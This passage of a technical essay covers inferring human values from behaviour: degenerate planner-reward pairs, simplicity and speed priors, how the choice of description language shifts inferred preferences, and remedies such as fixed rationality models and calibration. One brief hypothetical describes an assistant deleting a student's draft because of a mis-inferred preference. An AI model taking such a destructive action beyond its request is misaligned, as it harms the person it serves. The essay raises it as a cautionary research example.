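### Ruling out the bad pairs one at a time

Testing reward functions against obvious cases does not exclude all three degenerate pairs. One reader suggested such a test in the discussion of Armstrong's post. The reader had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, so any reward function that prefers the stabbing must be wrong. This rules out −R_π and many others, and perhaps also the zero reward, which favors neither action. But R_π passes the test because it gives the maximum reward to whatever the reader did.

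Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions. For example, assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational excludes all three degenerate pairs in the post. But he expected many other reward functions to be simpler than the sensible one and to pass the same tests. Ruling them all out would take more and more examples, until somebody had in effect specified the sensible reward function by hand. The reader thought this was too pessimistic and that a modest set of tests might leave mostly harmless candidates. Neither had a count of the bad pairs that remain.

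The number of bad pairs matters because their posterior weights add up. A thousand bad pairs that are each ten bits longer than the sensible pair have about the same total weight as the sensible pair. If many slightly different pairs would all be good enough, we should add up their weights too.

### Counting running time as well

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program takes to run, and the greedy pair is slow. To choose an action, the planner evaluates R_π for every available action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. With a thousand actions, choosing one takes about a thousand times as long as running the policy once. A *speed prior*, which penalizes running time as well as length, might therefore favor a more natural pair.

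Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the lengths of the planner and the reward function, so a thousandfold slowdown adds about 10 bits. The other adds the running time itself, which penalizes slow computation much more.

Neither measure removes the problem. The indifferent planner ignores the reward function, so it only runs the policy once. The greedy planner can be just as quick if it is allowed to read the program that computes the reward. It first checks whether that program has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs the policy once and takes that action. If not, it compares the rewards as before. Either way, it chooses the same action as the slow version. Their Proposition 10 extends Proposition 7 to both measures, though they only sketch the proof.

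Some simpler proposals also fail. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't help, because no reward function is simpler than zero. Limiting only the planner doesn't help either, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, we could treat the person as indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the afternoons, and so divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function however we like.

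Some critics of the argument still think a speed prior suits a finite mind better. A pure simplicity prior can favor very slow programs, such as one that simulates a universe with simple laws until somebody in it happens to write down the person's policy. A speed prior would avoid that, but the degenerate pairs would still be close to the best pair by the new measure, and we still wouldn't know whether the sensible pair was closer.

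In an editor's note to Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah points out that the post's proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of *regularization*, the methods machine learning uses to favor simpler models. He thinks the proof suggests that other methods would fail too.

### The part that is not proved

The argument that a simplicity prior picks the wrong pair also requires the reasonable pair to be longer than the degenerate ones. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9. They call a pair "reasonable" if it fits human judgments about rationality. They can't define this precisely, and they note that doing so would probably solve the whole problem, so they rely on three qualitative arguments.

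First, human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. An account of this *anchoring bias* has to include how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is more susceptible. A sensible pair contains all such details, because it determines how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation.

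The second argument is that people have to make many judgments to get from a policy to a sensible pair, and could have made them differently. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their own values. A particular sensible pair therefore contains information that is not in the policy, about whoever made these judgments.

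The third is that people have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior. The most explicit attempt is economists' theory of *revealed preference*, which assumes that people choose what they prefer, but someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the case more briefly. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy, so assumptions that don't come from behavior have to supply the rest.

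The same reviewer said the submitted paper had not justified its strong assumption that the sensible pair is complex. The reviewer later found the explanation in the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score.

### Could the sensible pair be the shortest?

Some critics accept both propositions but reject the conjecture. According to the *Occam sufficiency hypothesis*, the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Perhaps people want things and pursue them imperfectly, much as we think they do. The shortest program for their behavior might then contain one part for the wanting and another for the pursuing. A degenerate pair would have to include both parts, as in "ignore the reward and do what this planner would do with that reward function", and the extra code would make it a little longer than the sensible pair.

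This is consistent with Propositions 7 and 8. A standard identity in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity also helps to show what is in dispute. Up to a small constant, for any compatible pair,

K(pair) = K(policy) + K(pair, given the shortest program for the policy)

The first term on the right is the same for every compatible pair. For the degenerate pairs, the second term is only the length of a recipe. For the sensible pair, the second term is large if the conjecture is true and close to zero if the sufficiency hypothesis is true.

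This makes the first argument for the conjecture weak. If people's social security numbers affect what they pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine, that is a fact about their behavior, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it. Facts like this may make the policy enormously long, but its length counts equally against all the pairs. The sensible pair adds only the judgment that the effect is a mistake rather than a preference.

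The second argument is better because it concerns information that the policy lacks. But extra information doesn't always make a pair longer. The shortest program for a policy also contains more information than a list of the person's actions, since it shows one way to produce them, yet its length is by definition the complexity of the policy. The argument works if the judgments about what counts as a mistake are hard to work out from that shortest program. Picking one sensible pair out of a million would take only 20 bits, while specifying 200 independent yes-or-no judgments would take 200 bits.

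Armstrong's side answers that the sensible pair determines both the policy and a *bias function*, which measures how far the person falls short of their goals in each state. The bias is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the same in every state for the greedy pair's sign flip. For the sensible pair, it varies in a complicated way. A compressed file of two photographs must be larger than a compressed file of the first alone, unless there is an easy way to work out the second from the first. Similarly, the sensible pair must be more complex than the policy alone, unless there is an easy way to work out people's biases from their behavior. Nobody has found the easy way that the sufficiency hypothesis requires.

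The critics reply that this assumes the conclusion, because the two photographs are closely related if the hypothesis is true. They also discount the failure to find a method, because nobody has searched through all programs in order of length, and the shortest program for a person's behavior could have properties that no one has noticed. That is fair, but the hypothesis still has little positive support. We have no example of a shortest program for anyone's behavior, and no estimate of how long the second term is.

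A third possibility, which seems at least as likely as the other two, is that the shortest program for a person's behavior describes a brain with many interacting parts, none of which is a planner or a reward function. Someone would then have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct. Specifying these decisions would take extra bits, as conjectured, and philosophers might well disagree about them.

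### Does the argument also rule out physics?

The critics also argue that the case against Occam's razor would apply to physics too. Physicists explain the history of the world by laws that act on initial conditions, much as a planner acts on a reward function. Degenerate pairs are possible here as well. One has an empty void as its initial conditions and the single law "then everything happens as it did". Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. A short program can build either one from the true laws and conditions. The true pair is also complicated and contains information that the history lacks, and physicists have not yet found it. If these considerations don't weaken our trust in Occam's razor in physics, it is unclear why they should when we study people.

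One answer is that physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, and any pair that generates the right history is enough for that. With unlimited data and time to think, they would be finished, but someone who wanted to know a person's values would still have to choose among the pairs.

But scientists also ask what *would* have happened, for example whether publishing the launch codes for nuclear weapons would have led to a war. Under the law "then everything happens as it did", changing the initial conditions changes nothing that follows, so publishing the codes looks harmless. The critics conclude that science needs the right division into laws and conditions as much as the study of values needs the right planner and reward function. We may be able to avoid the division by describing the hypothetical event to a program that predicts well and letting it continue from there, but the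 program would still have to be trustworthy in situations that never arose.

A more important difference is that physicists see the same laws at work under many different conditions. They can find a law by dropping stones and then test it on the moon. A planner acts on reward functions, but we see what each person's planner does with only one. We never see the same person, with the same habits of thought, pursue entirely different ultimate goals, so we can't test a proposed planner the way we would test a proposed law.

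Another difference is that an assistant has to tell a person from their sign flip, because the two want opposite things even though they behave identically. We can also rewrite a physical theory with two minus signs that cancel, but nobody worries about which version is true, because both give the same answer to every question that physicists ask.

The comparison with physics weakens the argument for Conjecture 9, particularly the claim that complexity and past failures count against the sensible pair. It doesn't affect Proposition 8, which holds whether or not the sensible pair is the shortest.

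### Both possibilities in numbers

Nobody knows the actual lengths, so the figures below are illustrative. They apply if we use the usual simplicity prior and every pair yields the observed policy exactly.

Suppose first that the conjecture is right and the sensible pair is 200 bits longer than a degenerate one. The prior odds on the sensible pair are then 2^−200, or about 6 in 10⁶¹. A lifetime of observation would not change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behavior. An observer who trusted this prior would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

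Now suppose the sufficiency hypothesis is right. The sensible pair is the shortest, a degenerate rival is 20 bits longer, and the sign flip is 2 bits longer.

| Compared with the sensible pair | Extra length | Odds in favor of the sensible pair, before and after any data |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate pair | 20 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| Sign flip | 2 bits | 4 to 1 |

Here the prior makes the degenerate pair very unlikely, but it counts much less against the sign flip. If these three pairs were the only ones, the sensible pair would have a probability of 80%, and its sign flip would have nearly all of the remaining 20%. Even in this best case for Occam's razor, an observer would still see a one-in-five chance that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and watching the person for longer would not reduce it. To get odds of 1,000 to 1 against the sign flip, the two minus signs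 would have to add about 10 bits to the program's length, and how many bits they add depends on the programming language.

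## Test whether the choice of description language decides the result

Every simplicity prior measures description length in some language, and someone has to choose that language. In prediction, the choice hardly matters in the long run, because translating between languages adds at most a fixed length to any description. But when two explanations predict the same behavior, that fixed length can decide which one the observer ends up believing.

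### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Take two universal languages, A and B. A language is universal if it can run programs from any other language with the help of an *interpreter*. Suppose the shortest interpreter for B written in A has s bits. Putting it in front of a B program for some object x makes an A program for x, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + s

In the same way, K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + t, where t is the length of the shortest interpreter for A written in B. An object's complexities in two universal languages therefore differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This result is called the *invariance theorem*.

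The choice of description language has a limited effect on prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when Solomonoff induction predicts a binary sequence from a deterministic program, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the language changes this limit only by a constant, however long the sequence runs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) concede in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that for a short sequence, somebody can always find a language that makes any given continuation the most probable, but the language matters less and less as the sequence grows.

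For two explanations x and y, the prior odds depend on the gap between their lengths, K(y) − K(x). Switching from language B to language A can make y up to s bits longer and x up to t bits shorter, which changes the gap by up to s + t bits, so the prior odds in the two languages can differ by a factor of up to 2 to the power of s + t. Enough data will overcome this factor if behavior distinguishes x from y, but if both are compatible with the same policy, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the factor remains in the final odds.

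### Odds of 8 to 1 or 1 to 8

Suppose the sensible pair for some person takes 300 bits in language A and its sign flip takes 303, and that these lengths are reversed in language B. Even with unlimited data, an observer who uses A ends up with odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the sensible pair, while an observer who uses B ends up with odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the sign flip. If these are the only two pairs left, the first observer is 89% sure that the person wants what they seem to want, and the second is 89% sure that the person wants the opposite.

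If we replace the sign flip with a rival that predicts different behavior, changing the language still moves the odds by 6 bits, but each choice by the reliable tea drinker provides 1.2 bits of evidence on average. So the observer with the less convenient language needs about five more choices to reach the same conclusion.

Language B could just be A with one extra rule, which reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function whenever a program outputs them. Each pair's description in B is then as long as the description of its sign-flipped version in A. The extra rule would seem pointless to someone used to A, but someone who had learned B first would think A was the language with the pointless extra step.

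Larger changes are just as easy to make. Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme case is a language that encodes one's favorite pair as "0". Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a recipe for building such a language around any string. The program "0" outputs the favorite, and a "1" followed by any program of the old language does what that program did. The shortest program for any other object gets at most one bit longer. In Müller's example, the favorite is a string of a million coin tosses, and its probability rises from about 2^−1,000,000 to more than 1/2. If someone did this for the sign flip in language A, the flip would take 1 bit and the sensible pair 301, so the odds against the sensible pair would be 2^300 to 1.

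Requiring a language to be c-reasonable rules this one out for any c below 300, because reversing two signs would turn a 1-bit pair into a 301-bit pair. It rules out A or B only if c is below 3.

Someone can also change a language to make a pair and its sign flip almost equally long. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, show how to build a language in which applying any chosen operation adds at most one bit. In the new language, "1" followed by an old program runs that program, and "0" followed by a new program runs it and then applies the operation to the result. If the operation is the sign flip, no pair is more than one bit longer or shorter than its flip, so the odds between them are at most 2 to 1, even if they were 30 bits apart in the old language. The change adds at most one bit to the description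 of any object, and the predictions are about as good as before.

### A rival that the agent never tests

Leike and Hutter found a similar failure in agents that act on a simplicity prior instead of only predicting with it. They studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weights every computable environment by a universal prior, such as a simplicity prior, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected value, where value is a discounted average of future rewards, each between 0 and 1.

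Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. Let ξ be AIXI's usual weighted average of all environments. Leike and Hutter define a rival environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Their *dogmatic prior* leads to the mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as universal as ξ. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If ε is 0.01, the weights stay at about 99% and 1%, however long the agent follows π.

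Suppose following π is worth 0.33 under ξ, and so also under ν. Any other action is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is below 0.01. The agent therefore follows π, and will go on doing so as long as it expects a value above ε. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. If π gets every third bit right, the agent sticks with π and does worse than it would by tossing a coin. (An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes, because it has no future to fear for.)

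AIXI still learns to predict the results of following π, much as Ann and Bob learn to predict the cups. But it never learns what would happen if it did something else.

AIXI could discover its error by departing from π once. If it still received a reward, that observation would refute ν. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that two other kinds of agent explore enough to escape a bad prior. One uses *Thompson sampling*: it repeatedly draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were real. The other, *BayesExp*, explores whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. Exploration is risky because an environment may contain traps that no agent can escape, but an agent can't learn to act optimally in every environment without taking that risk. By contrast, no experiment can distinguish a decomposition from its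 sign flip, because both predict the same behavior in every environment.

### The words for rewards

People who infer preferences usually choose a list of variables in which to write rewards rather than a whole programming language, but this choice can have the same effect.

In the office with the kitchen, the tea reward depends on the walk and on returning with tea, while the walk reward depends on the walk and on returning without tea. An observer whose vocabulary has "walk" and "tea" can write the tea reward in two terms, but for the walk reward has to build "return without tea" out of "return" and "not tea". If the vocabulary has "walk" and "empty-handed return" instead, the tea reward has the longer description. Suppose building the missing term takes ten bits. Then a simplicity prior favors the tea reward by 1,024 to 1 in the first vocabulary and the walk reward by the same ratio in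 the second. Neither observer can use behavior to correct this preference without an experiment like the blocked corridor and a known planner with which to interpret the result.

Treating all possibilities as equally probable doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide what counts as one possibility. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine drawing 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white. If every number of black balls is equally probable, the chance of drawing exactly 500 is about 0.1%. If every sequence of colors is equally probable, the chance is about 2.5%, because more sequences contain 500 black balls than any other number. In another example, an observer of ravens starts recording "white" and "colored" separately instead of "not black". If the observer then treats every division of ravens among the three categories as equally probable,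 the chance that more than half of all ravens are black falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

More draws or more ravens would soon correct any of these priors, but more cups would not settle what the tea drinker prefers. Suppose an observer gives "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee" equal probability, and thinks the person is reliable with probability 0.6. After unlimited cups, 80% of them tea, the observer's probability that the person prefers tea is 0.6. A second observer agrees about the reliability but lists three preferences, "tea", "coffee with milk" and "coffee without milk", and gives each a probability of 1/3. After the same cups, this observer's probability for tea is 0.43. They disagree about which drink the person probably prefers because the second observer split the coffee preference into two.

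Rathmanner and Hutter point out that such relabeling and regrouping has little effect on a simplicity prior. A short program can translate between two labelings, so description lengths change by only a few bits. But a few bits are enough to reverse the odds between a pair and its sign flip.

### A flat prior over rewards is not flat over policies

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning often uses a flat prior on a cube, which makes every combination of rewards between −1 and 1 equally probable. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this prior can favor some policies over others, even though it seems to assume nothing.

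In the office example, suppose each of the four rewards is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the person is optimal with a discount factor of 0.9. They should walk to the kitchen if the reward for walking, plus 0.9 times the better of the two kitchen rewards, exceeds 1.9 times the reward for staying at the desk. The better of two random rewards tends to be above average, so this happens 58% of the time. Before seeing any behavior, then, the observer thinks the person is more likely to walk than stay. Adding a third option in the kitchen, such as returning with a biscuit, would raise the figure to 62%.

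Behavior reveals the policy, so it can correct this bias, but it can't correct how the prior spreads over the rewards that fit the policy. Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube with a region that limits how good each state is for the person and how much worse each action is than the best one. A flat prior on this region gives every relevant policy the same weight. But the region depends on the environment and the planner, and the weights may be unequal in another environment. Lazzati and Metelli use this prior to choose what to do when several rewards fit, and don't claim that anyone's rewards follow it.

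To choose, they average all the rewards in the region that fit the expert's behavior. For an optimal expert, the average in the states the expert visited is, apart from its scale, 1 for each action the expert took and 0 for each alternative. This matches the reward function R_π from the greedy degenerate pair in those states. For a maximum-entropy expert, the average is the logarithm of each action's probability, which fits any behavior.

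Planning with R_π works in the original office. But if somebody blocks the corridor, a planner with R_π keeps trying to go to the kitchen forever, because each attempt earns 1 and staying earns 0. Lazzati and Metelli saw something similar on a simulated grid where they reversed the effects of the arrow controls. Planning with the average reward mostly repeated the expert's actions, even though they now led in the opposite direction. An observer who favors no policy in advance and then averages the rewards therefore recovers little more than the expert's policy.

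### The search for a natural language

If one language were the natural one, we could use it. Müller looked for such a language by studying how universal machines emulate each other. The rigged machine with the million coin tosses needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to emulate the rigged one. So if we feed a machine random bits, and after each bit switch to whichever machine it is now emulating, we should rarely reach a rigged one. The long-run share of time spent at each machine would be a natural weight for it.

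Unfortunately, Müller proved that these shares don't exist. Some machines form an endless chain in which each emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. The random walk can enter the chain and never come back, so it doesn't settle into fixed shares.

The method does work for some restricted sets of machines. But for every such set, renaming the outputs gives another that works equally well, and Müller argues that any attempt to define a natural language will leave at least this ambiguity. One such renaming swaps every planner–reward pair with its sign flip, which is exactly how languages A and B differ, so this method would have left the odds at 8 to 1 or 1 to 8. We could insist that A uses the word "reward" correctly and B doesn't, but that would rely on an assumption about what people's rewards are, not on simplicity.

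Stricter definitions don't narrow the choice much either. Bauwens and colleagues compare two requirements. Kolmogorov required only that no other language give descriptions shorter by more than a constant. Ray Solomonoff also required that the machine be able to imitate any other machine when a fixed prefix is added to that machine's program. The second requirement excludes some machines but no complexity functions. In any language that meets the first requirement, no shortest program starts with a very long run of zeros, so programs that do start that way can be used to imitate other machines without changing any object's complexity.

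We could also put a prior on the languages. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does this for universal machines and updates their weights on a dataset. The method's total excess error relative to the program that generates the data stays below a fixed limit, so the average excess error per item goes to zero. But Young also proves that mixing machines yields exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. The result then depends on the choice of weights instead of the choice of machine.

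Equal weights on A and B give even odds between the pair and its sign flip. If A has a weight of 0.9 and B has 0.1, the odds are 7.3 to 1.7, or about 4 to 1, in favor of the sensible pair. The person's behavior can't change these odds.

### Do reasonable languages differ much?

Many people who work with Kolmogorov complexity would reply that all of this depends on contrived languages. Rathmanner and Hutter call the problem "more of a philosophical nuisance". A programming language with a long number built in can print that number with a short command, but the program compiled to assembly still has to contain the number. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore suggest that a language is natural if it has a short interpreter in some agreed reference language. Any two natural languages would then give every object nearly the same complexity.

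Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen language and a reference language, but object that this only moves the choice to the reference language. They admit that nobody has agreed on one, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Their own example also shows that the requirement isn't strict enough. With an ε of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the interpreter's length is mostly the length of a description of the policy π. If π is "do nothing", that description is short, so the dogmatic machine meets the requirement.

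Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that complexities measured in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is precise enough for his example, the complexity of *War and Peace*. Leonid Levin pointed out in 1977 that complexity often appears in an exponent, and that the difference should then be no more than tens of bits. A simplicity prior puts complexity in an exponent, so if switching languages changes the gap in complexity between two explanations by 400 bits, it changes their prior odds by a factor of about 10¹²⁰.

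Actual constructions need more than tens of bits. John Tromp designed a very compact language in which the universal program takes 425 bits, and one of the standard inequalities about complexity has a constant of 1,876 bits. Bauwens and colleagues recall that on 8-bit computers, an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal took several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. They regard this as only a rough analogy, but they see no practical hope of using a particular complexity function as a formal standard for statistical proof in court, where the complexity would also appear in an exponent.

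But these figures limit how much two languages could disagree about any objects, and the disagreement about two particular pairs may be far smaller. A sensible pair and its sign flip share almost everything, so most ordinary languages probably put them within a few bits of each other. The defenders are right that nobody would arrive at odds of 2^300 to 1 by accident, but a gap of only two or three bits makes the sign flip harder to rule out, because another ordinary language could reverse it.

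For the degenerate pairs, whether the choice of language decides the result depends on Conjecture 9. If the sensible pair is 200 bits longer than a degenerate one in the original language, it will also be longer in every language for which translating to and from the original adds less than 200 bits in total. A simplicity prior will then favor the wrong pair in all of these languages. If the two lengths are about equal, the choice of language may decide which pair is shorter.

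### Recompute the posterior in several languages

To test whether the language decided a result, an observer can repeat the calculation in other languages. The exact complexities are uncomputable, but the observer can compare the lengths of the shortest programs they can find. Suppose the four explanations of the tea drinker have the following lengths in bits.

| Explanation | Probability of picking tea | Language A | Language B | Language C |
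|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea, reliable | 0.8 | 300 | 303 | 306 |
| Prefers coffee, contrary | 0.8 | 303 | 300 | 306 |
| Prefers coffee, reliable | 0.2 | 300 | 303 | 300 |
| Prefers tea, contrary | 0.2 | 303 | 300 | 300 |

Languages A and B are the same as before. In language C, describing someone who mostly drinks tea takes six more bits. After seeing twenty cups, sixteen of them tea, the observer compares what each language implies about the next cup and about the person's preference.

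| Language | Next cup is tea: before any data | Next cup is tea: after 20 cups | Person prefers tea: before any data | Person prefers tea: after 20 cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After twenty cups, the predictions agree even though they started out different. But the probabilities for the preference, which started out equal, now differ as much as the languages do, and more cups won't bring them together. If the predictions still disagreed, the observer could collect more data. When the predictions agree but the inferred values differ, the observer should report that the choice of language determined those values.

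The languages tested should differ in ways that a colleague might reasonably have chosen, such as the list of variables, the grouping of the options, or the sign convention for rewards and planners. Including a language that encodes a rival as "0" proves nothing, because such a language would overturn any result. The observer should choose the languages before looking at the results, and report the gap in bits along with the odds. A gap of 3 bits can disappear with a small change of vocabulary, while a gap of 200 bits survives any change of language whose translators, one in each direction, total less than 200 bits.

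Even if all the languages agree, the inferred values may be wrong. The languages may share a bias, for example because the same few people designed them, or a large gap may favor a degenerate pair in every language.

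## Add assumptions or data that separate the remaining explanations

A simplicity prior often leaves a sensible planner–reward pair and its sign flip within a few bits of each other, so an observer needs something else to tell them apart. One option is a *normative assumption*, which separates pairs that fit the same behavior and can't be learned from behavior alone. "People usually get the drink they want" is a normative assumption, and so is any formula for turning rewards into action probabilities. The observer can also collect new kinds of data, such as choices whose purpose they already know, answers to questions, or the agent's own code. But these data separate the pairs only with a further assumption about how the data relate to values.

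### Fix a model of rationality

Most researchers assume a planner, usually Boltzmann choice with a positive β. This excludes the sign flip. It also excludes the indifferent planner, because a Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend on their rewards. Data from more environments can mostly remove the remaining ambiguity.

Nobody's choices follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and Abate work out which departures from it still let an observer draw correct conclusions. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best in the environment they watched, they can safely assume Boltzmann choice for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the observer needs to rank all policies correctly, they can be wrong only about β. If they assume perfect optimality instead, any departure from it can make their conclusions wrong by either standard.

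Suppose the drinks machine also sells cocoa, and a person likes tea best, then cocoa, then coffee. The coffee button is larger than the others, so they pick tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and cocoa 10%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice correctly infers that tea is their favorite but ranks coffee above cocoa. The error matters only when the tea runs out, because an observer choosing for them would then pick coffee instead of cocoa.

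The record from this machine can't reveal the mistake, because Boltzmann choice can produce any set of probabilities that contains no zero. The mistake might show once the tea is gone, when the inferred rewards imply three coffees for every cocoa. If the person then starts looking at the buttons and mostly takes cocoa, the model is wrong. A test like this can reject the formula, but passing it wouldn't show that the inferred rewards have the right sign, because the sign-flipped model makes the same prediction.

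Very small errors in the observer's model can matter too. With a β of ln 4, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.3% of the time, and someone who values coffee 0.01 more picks tea 49.7% of the time. An observer whose model is wrong by less than a percentage point can therefore infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of choice has this weakness, but their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely. In practice, the result mostly concerns people who are nearly indifferent between the options.

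A slightly wrong discount factor is more worrying, because it can mislead an observer about someone with strong preferences. Suppose the person in the office has a γ of 0.9 and assigns a reward of 100 to tea and −90.5 to the walk. A round trip is worth −90.5 + 0.9 × 100 = −0.5, so they mostly stay at the desk. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.89 will infer a reward of −89.5 for the walk, since −89.5 + 0.89 × 100 is also −0.5. An assistant that plans with the inferred rewards and the correct γ will then value a round trip at 0.5 and recommend the walk. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three standard planners, the inferred reward may not be even roughly correct, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

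Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in a model of choice by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and the assumed ones. Their worst case is as bad as Skalse and Abate's. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the inferred reward can be wrong by at least 70% of the largest distance between any two candidate rewards, even when the divergence is arbitrarily small. However, they construct this case by changing the person's behavior at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset.

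Real biases are probably smoother. Hong and colleagues show that if the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence, where c measures the strength of the curvature. Roughly, the condition means that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely. The tea drinker meets this condition. If they pick their favorite 75% of the time and the observer assumes 80%, the error in a reward difference of 1 is 0.21, within the bound of about 0.26. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but in their experiments with simulated agents and real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

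This theorem assumes that only one reward fits the data. It also offers little protection when the person is contrary, because an observer who assumes the person is reliable then makes a large error, with a divergence of 0.83 nats per cup.

Assuming the wrong kind of bias can be worse than misjudging its size. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to overvaluing immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

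An observer who correctly models a person's bias can learn more about that person's values from biased behavior than from rational behavior. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward that is.

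### Limit how badly the person chooses

An observer who doesn't trust any formula can assume less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. A reward function is *feasible* if nobody exceeds their limit under it, so adding another person can shrink the feasible set but not enlarge it.

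Suppose the tea drinker, who chooses tea 80% of the time, has nonnegative rewards for tea and coffee that add up to 1. Suppose also that they lose at most 0.2 per cup on average compared with always choosing the better drink. Every reward function that favors tea fits these assumptions, because choosing coffee 20% of the time loses at most 0.2 per cup on average. If only coffee had value, they would lose 0.8. The limit therefore rules out a strong preference for coffee but allows a mild one, as long as tea is worth at least 0.375.

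If the person is a contrary coffee lover, the limit excludes the truth, and the data will not reveal this. Even when these limits are too strict, they can't rule out every reward function on their own. Nobody can fall short under a reward function that gives every action the same value, so that one is always feasible. Kim and colleagues avoid such useless answers by choosing the feasible reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from some policy known to be much worse, which adds another assumption.

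When the limits are right, people who each know only part of a task can complement each other. Kim and colleagues simulated a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew one of them. They measured how far the best policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, compared with a drop from 0.564 to only 0.550 for a standard maximum-entropy method. They acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

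### Calibrate on choices whose purpose is known

Ann and Bob could measure the tea drinker's reliability instead of assuming it. Suppose the office manager sends the tea drinker to the machine ten times, each time to fetch a particular drink for a visitor. The tea drinker presumably wants to bring the right one, and does so eight times out of ten. A reliable person would do this with probability proportional to 0.8⁸ × 0.2², and a contrary person with probability proportional to 0.2⁸ × 0.8². The ratio is 4⁶, so the errands favor "reliable" over "contrary" by 4,096 to 1.

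This separates a decomposition from its sign flip, because the errands fix the reward and only the planner can vary. The table shows how it changes the probability that the person prefers tea, if 80% of their own cups are tea in the long run.

| Evidence | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited cups | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited cups and ten errands | 0.99999 | 0.9996 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that errands say nothing about the person's own cups | 0.995 | 0.91 |

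In the third row, the priors have almost washed out. But this assumes the person is as reliable when choosing for themselves as when choosing for a visitor. They might read the labels carefully on an errand and press a button out of habit the rest of the time. In the last row, Ann and Bob allow a 10% chance that, for this reason, the errands are no guide to how reliably the person chooses for themselves, in which case they keep their original beliefs about reliability. Bob then stays at 0.91, even after a thousand more errands.

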